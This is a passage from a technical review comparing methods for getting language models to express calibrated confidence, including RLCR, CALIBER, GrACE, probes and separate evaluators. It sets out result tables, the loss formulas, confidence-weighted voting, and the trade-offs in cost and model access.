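| RLCR | 0.8% | 4.9% | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 15.9% | 74.7% | 23.6% |
| Separate classifier | 33.6% | 1.5% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

RLCR's 0.8% reflects its coarse confidence values as well as its ranking. Across all error rates on mathematics, CARE was only slightly better than the classifier, with an AURC of 0.125 against 0.128, but its advantage was much clearer on other tasks. CARE's gains also vary by target model. With Gemma 4 E2B trained on mathematics, CARE allowed only 0.7% of the mathematics answers at a 5% error rate, although it allowed 37.7% at a 10% error rate, where RLCR allowed none.

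### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it answers. Training compares the first confidence with the share of right answers among all samples for the question, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. If six of eight answers are right, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Both comparisons use squared error, and a separate reward for correct answers discourages deliberate mistakes.

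The researchers trained two Cohere models (7B and 30B) on mathematics problems with numerical answers, using the same data and algorithm for every method. "DCPO target" is a simplified version of DCPO that keeps the mixed target but drops the separate rewards, so it doesn't test DCPO's main idea.

| Method | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
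| DCPO target | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly improved the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one on these problems. These results may be slightly too high, because Finlay and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same 1,000 test questions.

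The tests on unfamiliar tasks don't have this problem. On GPQA, the 30B model had an ECE of 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.143 with the two targets swapped. But even recent one-pass training can leave a model badly overconfident about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.399 and an accuracy of only 4.9%, which implies an average confidence of at least 35%.

Reasoning changed the stated confidence only a little. For the 7B model on unfamiliar tasks, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

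### GrACE: confidence as a token probability

GrACE doesn't require the model to write a number. Zhang and colleagues add a special token to the vocabulary, and after the answer the model takes one more token step. The confidence is the probability of the special token at that step:

$$c = \frac{\exp(e_{\text{conf}}\cdot h)}{\sum_{v}\exp(e_v\cdot h)}$$

Here h is the last-layer hidden state, e_v is the embedding of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the special token has a logit of 4 and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 20, the confidence is 54.6/74.6 ≈ 0.73.

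This score is continuous, and training can adjust it directly without needing the model to sample a rare number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses a similar score, the relative probability of two reserved tokens, in reinforcement learning.

GrACE gets its training targets in the same way as ActCab, from the accuracy of groups of finished answers with similar probe scores. So the training process of this one-pass method itself contains a small generate-then-evaluate system. The loss is

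$$L = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[(t_i - c_i)^2 - \gamma \ln p(\hat y_i \mid x_i)\Bigr]$$

with γ = 0.1. The first term moves the confidence towards the target t. The second keeps the model's original answers likely, so that learning to express confidence doesn't change how it answers. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 training questions per dataset and LoRA adapters with fewer than 0.5% as many parameters as the model.

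The table compares GrACE with P(True) and with stated percentages:

| Model and questions | ECE: GrACE | ECE: P(True) | ECE: stated | AUROC: GrACE | AUROC: P(True) | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B, TriviaQA | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.273 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.630 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, SciQ | 0.052 | 0.318 | 0.365 | 0.824 | 0.797 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.343 | 0.842 | 0.660 | 0.509 |
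| Llama 2 7B, SciQ | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 0.877 | 0.494 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.173 | 0.115 | 0.810 | 0.537 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.082 | 0.180 | 0.211 | 0.756 | 0.528 | 0.641 |

GrACE had the highest AUROC in all six cases, and fine-tuning changed task accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without any training, P(True) ranked Phi-3's trivia answers as well as GrACE did, but it was close to chance for Llama 3.1.

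Compared with APRICOT, GrACE's ECE was lower by an average of 3.9 percentage points and its Brier score by 2.5, while its AUROC was 5.0 points higher. (The paper's introduction gives smaller leads of 2.6, 1.8 and 4.4 points, which don't match its results.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to predict its own correctness better without an auxiliary model. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because APRICOT uses a much smaller text model and ActCab uses a single linear layer, while GrACE fine-tunes the target model itself. Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA evaluator would be a fairer comparison, because it differs from GrACE mainly in switching its adapter off while the model answers, but the experiments leave it out. GrACE's lead may therefore come from using a larger model to score the answers rather than from scoring them in one pass.

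Like an evaluator, GrACE depends on the finished answer. Moving its special token to a position before the answer lowered AUROC for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA from 0.842 to 0.557. Replacing the continuous score with ten tokens, one for each of ten confidence levels, lowered AUROC less, to 0.772.

### Choosing among several sampled answers

A fast confidence score is useful when a system samples several answers and has to choose one. A majority vote counts every sample equally, while GrACE can weight each vote by its confidence. If three samples say A with a confidence of 0.3 each and two say B with 0.8 each, B wins by 1.6 to 0.9. GrACE can also stop sampling as soon as one answer has a confidence of at least 0.8. The table shows accuracy with up to eight samples:

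| Model and questions | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Early stopping | Average samples with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MathQA | 79.6% | 81.8% | 80.5% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 86.3% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MathQA | 85.0% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 89.5% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.5 |

When used as voting weights, stated percentages provided most of the same benefit, with an accuracy of 81.1% for Llama on MathQA. But they failed as a stopping rule because they were so high that the system stopped after an average of 1.3 samples, and accuracy fell to 73.3%.

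### Is one pass cheaper?

Zhang and colleagues' speed comparison used P(True) to represent post-generation scoring, so it doesn't cover the faster evaluators. The saving depends on what the second stage would have been:

- **A second prompt.** The model reads the new instructions, and also the question and answer if the server hasn't kept its earlier computations, and then outputs a token or a short number. Reading is fast because a model can process existing text in parallel, but it has to write new text one token at a time. GrACE avoids the extra reading but still needs one extra token step.
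- **A separate model.** Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe a full-size classifier as doubling the cost of inference. That is roughly right for the amount of computation, and the second model also takes up memory. The extra waiting time is usually much shorter than the time needed to write a long answer, and Xiao and colleagues' shared 8B evaluator needed only an eighth of a second. A small text model such as APRICOT's needs far less computation.
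- **A probe.** CoCal's network took about 0.2 milliseconds, which is probably less than GrACE's extra token step, because that step requires a full pass through the target model.
- **Many samples.** Methods that need 10 or 20 additional answers are much more expensive than any one-pass score.

One-pass scoring can require long responses. RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence score. On HotpotQA, they used 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 for the model trained only on correctness. Skipping the analysis reduced this to 113 tokens but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.03 to 0.09. A yes-or-no verdict from a second prompt could well take less time than the full analysis.

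One-pass methods don't clearly require less training than scoring after generation. GrACE needs graded answers, a probe and fine-tuning of the target model, while a probe used directly as the evaluator doesn't need the fine-tuning. RLCR adds little compute to a reinforcement learning run that the developer is doing anyway, but a run done only for confidence takes a lot of compute.

Scoring an unfinished answer could save more computation, because the system can abandon a bad attempt early. In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what share of the possible continuations would end in a right answer. On GSM8K, the score after the first paragraph had an AUROC of 0.738 for Llama 2 13B and 0.668 for Qwen2.5 7B. At the second-to-last paragraph, the AUROC was higher for Llama, at 0.777, but slightly lower for Qwen, at 0.653.

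### Access, replacement and independence

Cost is often less important than what the developer can access and change:

| Method | Access to the target model | Can it change the answers? | When the target model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for answer and percentage | Text | Yes | Check calibration again |
| RLCR, DCPO, CALIBER, CARE | Weights, for training | Yes | Train again |
| GrACE | Weights and token probabilities | Slightly | Train again |
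| Second prompt | Text, or token probabilities for P(True) | No | Check calibration again |
| Small text model | Text | No | Usually retrain on new graded answers |
| Probe | Hidden states | No | Retrain on new graded answers |
| Many samples | Text | No | Check calibration again |

A developer who uses a commercial model through a text interface can't train its weights, so prompting is the only one-pass method available. The company that runs the model can use any of them, but if it changes the weights to improve a one-pass score, it also has to check that the answers haven't become worse. The company can replace a separate evaluator without changing the target model, and a shared evaluator such as the one by Xiao and colleagues may not need retraining when the target model changes.

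One-pass scores, P(True) and repeated samples all come from the same weights that produced any mistake, and probes use the same model's hidden states. An independent check needs a different model, preferably from another family and with enough knowledge to detect the error. That model can still use the one-pass score as an input, as Mbacke and colleagues' classifier does with the target model's stated confidence.
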